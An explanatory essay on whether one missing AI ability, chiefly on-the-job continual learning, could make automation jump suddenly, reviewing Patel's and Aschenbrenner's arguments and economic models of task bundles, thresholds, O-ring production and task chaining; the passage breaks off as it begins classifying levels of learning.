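# Single missing abilities, such as continual learning, as a cause of sudden automation

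## The claim that one missing ability holds back automation

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, pass many exams written for experts, but few firms can have one do a job unsupervised. Some writers attribute this gap to a single missing ability that most jobs need, usually the ability to learn from experience at work. They expect automation to increase suddenly once developers add it. Others think that several things are missing, or that firms will find ways to work around the missing ability, and they expect a more gradual change.

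AI models have scored higher on hard mathematics than on paid work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that are difficult even for professional mathematicians, according to Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI agents' work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent less than a year earlier. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of their own research organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models scored 65% on average by the standards the staff apply to each other.

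### Weights, context windows and jobs

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. Developers then train the model further, partly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. After that, they freeze the weights and release the model. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* notes that, in the systems of October 2026, nothing a user shows the model after release becomes part of it, including documents and stated preferences.

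A released model does have a context window, the text it can take into account at once: instructions, attached files and the conversation so far. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for about two million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 25 novels. A model can adapt to examples and corrections in the window without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The adaptation is lost when the session ends unless software saves notes and loads them into the next one. Transformer compares this arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes tattooed on his skin.

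The difference between a task and a job matters just as much. A task is one piece of work with a stated goal, such as tidying a transcript. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for months or years, along with everything that connects them, such as knowing which client complained last spring. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of economically useful digital work and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They concluded that high scores would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

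An AI system that could take over a whole job is often called a drop-in remote worker. A firm could hire it into a computer-based job much as it hires a person, with little redesign of the work. Some descriptions of such a worker include the ability to keep learning. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a model that learns every day, perhaps through overnight updates to its weights, and can still use what it learned from a failure 200 days earlier.

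### Patel's essay of June 2025

The best-known statement of the claim comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he wrote that he thought large companies were not using language models to transform their work because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models. He disagreed with the usual explanation, which was that managers were timid.

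Patel's evidence came from running his own business. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models for the work that follows a recording. He asked the models to rewrite automatic transcripts the way a person would, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short, self-contained jobs with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model about as well as any work could. He rated the results five out of ten, but the lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. A human editor who starts at five improves because she notices her own mistakes and learns what the audience likes. With a model, Patel could only keep rewording the instructions.

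Patel illustrated the problem by comparing it to teaching the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel argued that users can teach a model only through written instructions like these.

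Patel considered some obvious replies. Developers can use RL to train a model further on a particular skill, but somebody has to build a practice environment for each piece of the work, and his editors had needed none. He thought it possible but very hard for a smarter model to build its own practice problems from a user's general feedback. He also granted that models improve within a session. After he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay himself, the model made good suggestions for the next one, but it had lost that feel for his style by the end of the session. Some products try to preserve what the model has learned by compressing the session into a summary. He had watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, undo an improvement he had worked hard for because the summary left out the reason for it.

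On this basis, Patel estimated that under 25% of white-collar employment would be lost if AI progress stalled completely. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even in that case. Patel expected many tasks to be automated but most workers to keep their jobs, as his own transcript editor had. He gives no calculation for the figure, and it is best read as an informed guess. He says he is not an AI researcher, and he had tested the models on one small media business.

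He also named two dates at which he would take an even bet. By 2028, he expects even odds of an AI system that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts across websites and emailing people for missing invoices. By 2032, he expects even odds of AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, understand the channel and its audience as deeply as a person would.

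Only the 2032 date depends directly on continual learning. Patel put the tax bet as late as 2028 because operating a computer is difficult for models. There is no large body of recorded computer use to train on, and a model may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. So he identifies at least two missing abilities. The argument for a jump still holds because he expects computer use to come first, so that obstacle should be gone by the time continual learning arrives.

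Patel expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solve continual learning (a system's ability to keep improving from experience after release without losing what it already knew). Copies at work throughout the economy would learn their jobs as people do and, unlike people, could pool what they learned. But he thinks a broken early version will come before the full solution, because competition pushes companies to release things early. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* develops this expectation of progress in stages. The two forecasts are in tension, though both can hold if the early versions are too weak to be worth much.

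In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel repeated his main point that what models learn at work has to get back into their weights.

### Aschenbrenner's removable limits

A year before Patel's essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described models as held back by limits that engineers could remove. He made the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript released on 4 June 2024. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, divides AI progress into three parts: more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling". Unhobbling is his term for fixes, often cheap ones, that let a model use abilities it already has.

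His simplest example is arithmetic on a scratchpad. A person who had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and until recently that was how people used language models. Prompting a model to write out its steps made it much better at mathematics without making the network larger. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which tested versions of GPT-4 on tasks that required independent action. The base model scored 5% and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. Better training after the main run, together with tools and supporting software, raised the same base model's score to nearly 40%.

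Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without thinking first, could not work independently for a week, and knew almost nothing about the firm using them. He singled out three problems to fix. The first, which he called the onboarding problem, was that GPT-4 resembled a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and had not read any company documents. He suggested that a very long context window might fix this. The second was poor computer use, and the third was too little time to think. GPT-4 could use a few hundred tokens of reasoning coherently, which is a few minutes of human thought at his rate of 100 tokens a minute, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He called this gap an overhang, meaning ability that already exists but cannot be used until a missing piece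 is in place.

Once the repairs were made, he expected something close to a drop-in remote worker by 2027, possibly on top of a base model not much better than GPT-4. He also gave a reason, unrelated to learning, to expect a jump. Firms have to do a lot of tedious work to rebuild their procedures around weaker systems, but little to use a drop-in worker. If the drop-in worker arrives while firms are still struggling to fit in its predecessors, much of the value of both arrives together, and the rise could be "somewhat discontinuous", an effect he called a sonic boom.

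Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in such forecasts. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that he turned the manuscript into the investment thesis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, was among the critics who questioned his assumptions early. Developers have since loosened several of the limits on his list. The agents in the Center for AI Safety test reasoned at length, operated a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and had up to 24 hours for each project. They still fell short of the professional on most projects, so at least one important limit remained, whether or not it was on his list.

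### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner listed several limits, but the claim examined here is that a single one can hold back automation. A gating capability, as the term is used here, is an ability whose absence is the only thing keeping AI from doing many jobs. There are three main candidates.

Patel's candidate for the missing ability is continual learning. The form that matters for employment is on-the-job learning, which means continually learning one particular job at roughly the speed and depth of a human employee. The second candidate is reliability over long tasks, which Aschenbrenner came close to naming when he complained that models start to go wrong after a while. The third is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per example or attempt. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* contrasts the amount of text in a human childhood with the vastly larger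 amount that models need. The candidates overlap. A single workplace supplies few examples of anything, so a system that learns little from each one will also be poor at learning on the job.

Neither Patel nor Aschenbrenner sets the argument out in steps. Spelled out, it needs six premises:

1. *Absence*: today's AI systems lack the ability.
2. *Common need*: a large share of jobs require it.
3. *No workaround*: firms cannot get the same result at a tolerable cost by other means, such as stored notes or reorganised work.
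4. *Nothing else missing*: AI systems meet the other requirements of those jobs, or will by the time the ability arrives.
5. *Sudden arrival*: the ability goes from too weak to good enough within a short time.
6. *Fast deployment*: firms put it to work soon afterwards.

Together they imply a jump in automation. The first four amount to the claim that a gating capability exists. Only the last two concern speed, so someone could accept the first four and still expect a slow transition.

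### What follows if a premise fails

If models already have the supposedly missing ability, its arrival cannot cause a future jump in automation, and the shortage of AI employees must have some other cause. Latent Space, after early access to GPT-6 Astra, called it a fully capable AI engineer that stays coherent over billions of tokens of a single piece of work. That report comes from enthusiasts and covers one occupation, and staying coherent is not the same as getting better at a job over six months. But it does show why the test for a missing ability has to be what a system can do rather than how it works. Frozen weights show that a system lacks continual learning only if nothing else can do what updating the weights would do.

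If *common need* fails, the jump is smaller, because the missing ability holds back only the jobs that require it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, observing that Patel does unusually demanding work and that most white-collar hours go to far less customized tasks. But if most jobs do not need on-the-job learning, its absence cannot explain why AI systems had not already taken over most jobs.

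Workarounds would also shrink the jump, and might remove it, because firms would automate the work gradually before the ability arrived. Mowshowitz thought Patel had given up too early, since he could have loaded the context window with examples of his edits. Similarly, a programmer can leave a comment in the code explaining why an improvement should stay. A reader Mowshowitz quotes asked whether firms need humanlike labour at all, or could arrange their work around the labour models can supply. *Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further, arguing that context plus stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, although the training method it proposes is an untested sketch.

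Perhaps the most damaging possibility for the claim is that something else is missing as well. AI could then gain the ability and still be unable to do the jobs, so there would be no jump at that point. A jump could still follow if one last obstacle were later removed for many jobs at once, but a different ability would have caused it. If different jobs required different missing abilities, automation would spread gradually. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied beneath Patel's essay that something other than learning on the job was the limit for most useful tasks. He wrote in 2025 that software agents mostly failed because they were bad at acting independently or got confused. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, was sure that something was missing but could not say what. He listed memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as debatable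 guesses.

The freelance results give Greenblatt's view some support. The share of projects done to a professional standard rose about sixfold in under a year, while released models still had frozen weights. Better models and supporting software produced that gain, so on-the-job learning cannot have been the only thing missing on those projects. However, a freelance project with a written brief gives a worker little chance to learn on the job, so the result is weaker evidence about permanent positions.

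If the ability improves gradually, automation may reach the same level but will take longer to get there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, told Patel that in the scenario, developers add a round of training on fresh workplace data every week and eventually every day, until more elegant methods replace the makeshift ones. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, took the opposite view in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that this looked to him like the sort of limitation that holds until somebody discovers a "magic trick". His example was using RL to train models to reason step by step.

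Slow deployment has a similar effect at a later stage, since AI capabilities would jump while employment changed over years. In his "sonic boom" argument, Aschenbrenner argued that a drop-in worker would avoid most of this delay, though he conceded that regulation or social choice could slow automation in medicine and law.

### How the claim differs from recursive self-improvement

Forecasts of sudden change often rest instead on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the next round of research faster. Aschenbrenner relied on this as well as on his removable limits. He argued in *From GPT-4 to AGI* that automating AI research alone would be enough, since millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less and overcome the remaining obstacles themselves. This argument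 does not depend on a single missing ability, because AI research can become automatable through steady improvement in all the abilities it requires.

Patel thought that a system that pooled what it learned across many workplaces could become superhuman quite quickly, even without the research loop or any further progress in algorithms. Greenblatt cautioned that learning from few examples might take a great deal of computing power, which would slow the system's progress.

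The two mechanisms can operate together. Kokotajlo said he mainly disagreed with Patel about when AI would be able to learn on the job, which he gave even odds of happening by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems better than any human programmer to speed up research so much that an innovation that seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the same year. Greenblatt similarly guessed that AI research would be fully automated before AI matched the best humans at learning on the job. In both accounts, a missing ability might well appear suddenly, but the cause would be faster research. A burst of automation after that would be weak evidence that the missing ability had been holding automation back, because faster research could have improved every other requirement at the same time.

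## How steady progress could produce a jump in automation

AI systems could improve steadily for years while the number of jobs they can take over hardly changes, and then most of those jobs could come within reach at nearly the same time. One reason is that a job consists of many tasks, and a single task that AI cannot do may keep a person in the job. Another is that many jobs may need roughly the same level of some ability. In economists' models, better AI mostly causes abrupt changes inside a firm, and an abrupt change across a whole economy requires further assumptions.

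### Measuring a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* offers a convenient way to measure how sudden an advance is. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) AI Impacts, the research group that published it, studies how AI might develop. It calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and measures the size of the discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and one release added 250, that would be a discontinuity of five years. AI Impacts gives a real example from a rating list of chess programs, on which the record rose in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

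AI Impacts acknowledges using judgement to decide how to draw the past trend. The measure also fails when the trend starts from zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world presumably went from none to one on the first day of production, which amounts to infinitely many years of progress at once. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and uninteresting. A count of AI systems in permanent accounting jobs would show the same kind of uninformative jump, since the count has to leave zero on some particular day.

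The choice of what to plot matters even more. AI Impacts expects broad measures to move more smoothly than narrow ones, so jumps should be rarer in transport miles per dollar than in scooter miles per dollar, and most common in Xootr miles per dollar. For automation, the same advance can look dramatic or minor depending on whether the chart shows the level of the missing ability, the share of tasks AI can do, the share of jobs it can do from start to finish, or the economic value it produces.

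### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks, and each task independently has a 10% chance of requiring an ability that AI lacks. AI can do all the other tasks, which make up 90% of the total. But it can take over a job only if none of the job's 20 tasks requires the missing ability, which is true of about 12% of jobs (0.9²⁰).

When developers add the missing ability, the share of tasks AI can do rises from 90% to 100%, and the share of jobs it can do rises from 12% to 100%. This would look like the last small gain in a long rise to someone tracking tasks, but like a sudden jump to someone tracking jobs.

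The new ability could save a small or large share of the hours people work, depending on how much it costs to pass work between people and machines. If firms had already given AI every task it could do, and all tasks take equally long, AI was already saving 90% of the hours, and the new ability saves only the last 10%. If passing work back and forth costs too much, firms will have left people to do the jobs AI could only partly do, and the share of hours saved will jump from 12% to 100%, as will the share of jobs automated. Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" argument assumes high costs of roughly this kind.

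The figure of 20 tasks per job is arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to it. Before the advance, AI could already do 59% of jobs if each had five tasks, but only 1.5% if each had 40. Tasks may also not be stable enough to count, because where one ends and the next begins depends on how a firm organises its work. A reader made this point in a comment on *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on AI and jobs by the economist Joshua Gans.

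The result changes more if AI also lacks four other abilities, each needed for 5% of tasks. AI can then do about 73% of tasks but only 0.2% of jobs. Supplying the original ability raises those figures to 81% and 1.7%. The share of jobs still grows about eightfold, as it did when nothing else was missing, but it remains so small that an economist looking at employment figures would probably miss the change.

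The order in which the abilities arrive then determines which one appears to matter. The table shows the share of jobs AI can do after each ability arrives, with the original ability coming either first or last.

| Abilities supplied so far | Original ability first | Original ability last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Two | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| Three | 13% | 4.4% |
| Four | 36% | 12% |
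| All five | 100% | 100% |

Whichever ability comes last produces the largest jump. If one ability arrived each year, progress in the final year would be nearly three times the previous year's in the middle column and about eleven times in the right-hand column. That jump would depend on the four earlier abilities, but observers might conclude that the last one had been holding everything back. Patel's argument therefore depends on computer use coming first. If he is wrong about the order, continual learning could arrive with little visible effect.

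Bundling does not produce a jump when the missing ability arrives a little at a time. Suppose the share of tasks beyond AI's reach shrinks by two percentage points a year, from 10% to zero. The share of jobs AI can do then rises from 12% to 19%, 29%, 44%, 67% and finally 100%. Growth speeds up, but the gain in the last year is only about one and a half times the gain in the year before.

#### If needs cluster in certain jobs

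The calculations so far assume that tasks needing the ability are scattered at random across jobs, which is surely false. A job that calls for on-the-job learning in one task probably calls for it in others. In the extreme case, one job in ten needs the missing ability for every task and the other nine never need it. AI without the ability can then do 90% of tasks and 90% of jobs, so gaining it adds only ten percentage points to the share of jobs AI can do. At the opposite extreme, the ability is still needed for 10% of tasks, but every job contains exactly two of them. AI can then do no jobs before it gains the ability and all of them afterwards, a jump of a hundred points.

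In an intermediate case, half of all jobs never need the ability, and each task in the other half has a 20% chance of needing it. AI can then do about 51% of jobs before it gains the ability. Mowshowitz's complaint that Patel does unusually demanding work is in effect a claim that the need for on-the-job learning is similarly concentrated in certain jobs.

Clustering among the *other* missing abilities has the opposite effect. In the case with five missing abilities, if all the tasks needing the other four belong to one-fifth of jobs, the original ability is the only obstacle to automating the remaining four-fifths. When it arrives, the share of jobs AI can do rises from about 10% to 80%, instead of from 0.2% to 1.7%. So one ability can cause a large jump even when several are missing, provided that the others are needed in only a limited group of jobs.

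Average figures for how many tasks AI can do are therefore a poor guide to the size of a future jump. Gans makes a similar point about exposure scores, which economists use to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. Two occupations can have the same average exposure even if it is concentrated in a few tasks in one and spread across all tasks in the other.

### An ability that improves by degrees

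An ability such as learning on the job is rarely either absent or present. Let q stand for its level, on a scale from 0 to 1, and give each job a threshold, the lowest level at which AI could do that job. F(q) is the share of jobs whose thresholds lie below q. Then

speed of automation = f(q) × dq/dt

where f(q) measures how densely thresholds are packed around the current level and dq/dt is how fast the level is rising. Automation is fast when AI improves fast or when it passes through a crowded stretch of thresholds.

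If q, the level of the ability, rises by 0.1 every year and the thresholds at which jobs become automatable are spread evenly between 0 and 1, AI becomes able to do another 10% of jobs each year for ten years. If the thresholds instead follow a bell curve around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, most jobs need nearly the same level. AI can then do about 0.1% of jobs when q is 0.55, 16% a year later, 84% the year after that, and nearly all of them the following year. About 68% of jobs become automatable in a single year, even though the ability improves no faster that year than before.

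By AI Impacts' measure, this could be a small discontinuity or a very large one, depending on which period sets the earlier trend. The 68 points equal a little over four years of progress at the previous year's rate, but more than twenty years at the average rate of the previous five years. The size of the jump also depends on how tight the cluster is. With a standard deviation of 0.1, 38% of jobs would be automated in the busiest year, compared with about 20% with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is only twice the pace of the even spread.

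In the model, an ability can go from too weak to good enough for most jobs within a year while improving steadily, so the premise of *sudden arrival* does not require a sudden invention. Buterin's "magic trick" would instead work through a jump in the ability itself. If a discovery lifted q from 0.3 to 0.8 in one year, half of all jobs would come within reach even if thresholds were evenly spread.

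#### Reasons for thresholds to cluster

The obvious reason for thresholds to cluster is that AI has to compete with people. A system slightly worse than the available applicants may be worth little to an employer, while one slightly better may be worth a great deal. If applicants are similar in skill, many jobs will have similar thresholds. AI Impacts considered this argument and found it weak, because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage over any one person varies from task to task. It made an exception for cases where an employer must choose either the person or the machine. A drop-in remote worker comes close to that exception, so the objection is weaker against claims like Patel's than against claims about AI in general. But employers also differ in the wages they pay and the mistakes they can tolerate, which would spread the thresholds out.

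AI Impacts has another reply, based on economic value. Suppose a gun that fired bullets at just over 500 metres a second were a hundred times as useful as one that fired them at just under. Manufacturers whose guns reach 100 metres a second would pay almost a hundred times as much to build the faster gun early, rather than wait for ordinary progress. Bullet speed would then jump, but the gun would cost so much that value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts suggests nuclear weapons as a possible example, because explosive power per unit of weight jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously jump. It calls the argument theoretical and says it does not know how well the evidence supports it.

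For AI, this suggests that developers would first reach the valuable level of learning ability by a very expensive method, and only employers with very expensive staff would buy it. Automation would then spread as the price fell. The argument is persuasive if money can buy the ability early, for instance through enormous computing power for each AI worker. It is weaker if the ability depends on an idea that nobody has had, since extra spending may not bring that idea much closer.

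The quality of work could also jump. A system needs a minimum level of every required ability before it can replace a person, and by the time it gains the last one, it may be far better than people at the others. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. When they become safe enough for general use, they might already be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly. But the group argues that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with navigation software. It concedes that this isn't true of every strength, since a computer's speed doesn't help a driver who still has to steer. An office system that writes a report in seconds may also save little time if a person then has to spend a day adding what the system doesn't know about the client.

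### Work that depends on every task

The models above treat each task as something AI either can or cannot do. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a formula, known as the O-ring theory, in which the quality of every task matters. As Collins explains in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, the name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one minor part, an O-ring, failed in the cold, although thousands of other components worked. A firm with an excellent product can similarly fail because of bad marketing.

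Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one reduces the value of the whole. Leaving out the terms for capital and the number of workers, output is

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the chance that the worker performs that task properly. With 20 tasks, output is 82% of its maximum if each is done properly 99% of the time, and 36% if each is done properly 95% of the time. Kremer used the idea to explain why incomes differ so much between countries and why firms tend to put highly skilled workers together.

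Under the formula, one weak task greatly reduces output. If AI performed 19 tasks perfectly and the twentieth properly only 10% of the time, output would be a tenth of the maximum, and fixing that task would raise it tenfold. If AI performed each of the other 19 tasks properly 95% of the time, fixing the weak one would still raise output tenfold, but only from about 4% of the maximum to 38%. As in the bundle model, fixing a weak task helps more when the other tasks are already done well.

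Steady improvement therefore produces steep growth in output. In the Center for AI Safety's freelance test, for example, the share of projects finished rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. If each project had 20 equally difficult parts that all had to be right, a rise in the success rate on each part from 83% to 91% would be enough to explain this. Real projects do not divide so neatly, but the calculation shows that a sixfold rise in finished work need not mean that agents gained a new ability. Kremer's formula gives a steep but continuous curve, so an actual jump also requires a decision by the firm.

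### Why firms might automate several tasks at once

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) added that decision and found that a firm may automate several tasks at a time even when machine quality improves smoothly. The economist Alex Imas sets out the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, a. Output is the product of all the qualities. Without machines, the worker produces the most by dividing the time equally, which gives an output of (ah/n)ⁿ.

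The firm can rent a machine for any task. The machine does the task at a fixed quality θ and costs r. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k, and output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The extra time improves every task the worker still does, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. In a job with 20 tasks, automating ten doubles the quality of the other ten. Under the formula, output before subtracting the rent then rises if the machines are even slightly more than half as good as the worker was at the automated tasks.

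An example with invented numbers shows how a small improvement in machines can cause a jump in automation. Suppose a job has three tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. A worker doing all three achieves quality 1 on each, so output is worth 1. Each machine does one task at quality 1.3 and costs 2 to rent. With one machine, the worker has 1.5 times as long for each of the other two tasks. Output is 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 2.9, which leaves 0.9 after rent, less than with no machines. With two machines, the worker has three times as long for the last task. Output is 1.3 × 1.3 × 3, or about 5.1, which leaves 1.1 after rent, so the firm should rent two. If the machines' quality were 1.28, it should rent none. Improving quality from 1.28 to 1.3 therefore takes the firm from automating nothing to automating two of the three tasks, because each machine makes the other more valuable.

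The worker in this example still has a job and may be better paid. Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck and good work on them is worth more. Gans cautions that the effect on wages is hard to predict once a firm could credibly automate everything, because the worker's contribution may be more valuable than ever, but the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

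Imas argues that firms have the strongest reason to automate when only one task is left. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. The firm saves the worker's whole wage if no human tasks remain afterwards, but it still has to employ the worker if 19 do. He therefore worries more about jobs built around a few core tasks, such as long-haul trucking, than about management consulting, which combines seven or eight. A reader's comment beneath the essay goes further, saying "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not" and predicting an extremely abrupt change for white-collar staff.

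The reader's prediction fits the single-missing-ability argument well, but the model does not guarantee it. If quality is proportional to time, a worker who spends all day on the last of 20 tasks does it 20 times as well as before and is very hard to replace. Few real tasks improve that much with extra time. If the benefit of concentrating runs out early, firms lose less by automating the last task. In either case, the model describes a decision inside one firm and does not explain why thousands of firms would make the same decision in the same year.

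### Chains of neighbouring steps

The order of steps in a job can also make automation abrupt. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. The firm can also have AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and ask the worker to check only the last one. For example, a data scientist might define the business question and leave AI to fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report. The data scientist would then check the draft and present the findings in person.

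AI succeeds at step i with probability α raised to the power dᵢ, where α is the general quality of AI and dᵢ is the difficulty of that step. The worker checks the output and has AI try again until it succeeds. The expected time spent on a chain is the time needed to check its last step, divided by the probability that every step succeeds. Adding a step to the chain saves human effort but makes failure more likely.

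A firm can save time by giving AI a step that it does badly. In one of the researchers' examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, it should give AI only the last one, and the work takes 35.4 units in total. If AI does all three in a chain, the total is 15.6 units. AI usually fails at the middle step, but repeated attempts still take less time than having a person do the first two steps.

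Whether steps are worth automating can also depend on their order. Demirer and colleagues compared two orders of the same four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of time. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with one check, and the total falls to about 24.

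Another of their examples has one hard step and one easy step, which together take a person 14 units of time. As AI improves smoothly, the firm doesn't use it until α reaches 0.5, so improvements before then save no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easy step, and the time required falls slowly to about 10.3 units. Above 0.92, the firm chains both steps, and the time required falls to 4 units when α reaches 1. Per unit of improvement in AI, this last stretch saves about nine times as much time as the one before it.

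However, the firm switches when the two arrangements cost the same, so its cost does not jump. In this version of the model, that cost consists entirely of human time. People therefore go abruptly from doing one of the steps to only checking the result, but their hours change continuously and then fall more steeply. Over a longer period, the firm can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Jobs that need fewer skills pay lower wages, but each extra boundary adds time lost in handing work over. Demirer and colleagues find that better AI could make jobs either broader or narrower.

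The model assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that checking a long chain takes no more effort than checking its last step. The second assumption seems generous for work such as data analysis, where a polished report can hide an early mistake. The researchers say that chaining still helps if each extra step adds only a little checking. If human review is slow and expensive, it could become the next bottleneck.

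Demirer and colleagues also tested the idea against data on existing work. They combined human ratings of which tasks AI could help with and Anthropic's records of which tasks people use AI for. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and from sequences that a language model generated for a wider range of occupations. Steps done by AI appeared next to each other far more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. Among workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, those where the suitable steps were more scattered used AI for less of the work.

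These results are good evidence that the position of a step matters, but weaker evidence for jumps, because the tests compare workflows and do not follow firms through a reorganisation as AI improves. Neighbouring steps may also share something that the ratings miss, such as the software people use. The researchers checked that their findings did not depend on the prompt used to generate the sequences, and that these sequences largely agreed with ones produced without a language model.

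### From one firm to the whole economy

If each firm reorganised overnight, but on different dates spread over ten years, the national figures would rise smoothly. This is the threshold model applied to firms instead of jobs. Demirer and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, the combined production of the firms in their model follows a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, a standard formula in which output responds smoothly to changes in inputs. Their model therefore predicts jumps in how a firm arranges its work but does not imply a jump in the economy as a whole.

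A single missing ability could bring the dates when firms reorganise closer together. In the chaining model, one could represent the lack of that ability as a source of difficulty in many steps, across firms of every kind. An AI release that supplied the missing ability would make all those steps easier on the same day. Firms would still differ in how close they were to reorganising, so the size of any jump in automation would depend on how many of them faced no other obstacle.

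Changes can also come one occupation at a time. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) presents a model in which automation advances steadily from less expert tasks to more expert ones. Automation raises the wages of experts in an occupation until it reaches the most expert task they do. After that, anyone can do what remains of the job, so wages fall, a "sudden influx" of less expert workers enters the occupation, and employment in it rises. *Expertise* gives the example of taxi drivers, whose number in the United States more than tripled between 2000 and 2018 while their relative wages fell by 5%. The model assumes that some generic tasks can never be automated, so it cannot produce an occupation without people. But it shows that steady automation may abruptly change wages and who does the work, with no loss of jobs in that occupation.

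Automation can jump across the whole economy more easily if one firm's decision affects the next firm's. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) describes such a link through consumer demand. Wages pay for much of what firms sell, so how much a firm gains from replacing workers rather than assisting them depends on what other employers choose. Automation can then be self-fulfilling, because each firm that replaces workers makes doing so more attractive to others. In this account, the AI model is already available to everyone, so a wave of automation could begin without any new ability.

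By contrast, *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which full automation, if it happens, always finishes slowly. Data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take on new ones. In the final stage, the share of tasks done by people declines as a power law in time, so each further halving takes longer than the last. For instance, if the share fell in inverse proportion to time and stood at 10% after ten years, it would reach 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. Although the share of tasks automated would rise slowly during that period, the bundle model shows that the share of whole jobs automated could still rise quickly if the last human tasks were spread thinly across many jobs and disappeared together.

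## What continual learning is and how current systems approximate it

The premises that current systems lack continual learning (*absence*) and that nothing can substitute for it (*no workaround*) are each only partly true. Products such as ChatGPT already remember facts about a user by storing notes, but they are much worse at learning to do a particular job well. Designs that let a model change its own weights as it works have so far run only at small scale.

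### Levels of learning on the job

An employee who spends a year in a job learns in at least four ways. She remembers facts and preferences, such as which client wants invoices in German. She adapts her behaviour to the workplace, such as by writing shorter reports after noticing that her manager reads only the first page. She acquires new skills, such as running software that only this firm uses. She also uses what she has already learned to learn faster, so she might master the third such program in days when the first took weeks.

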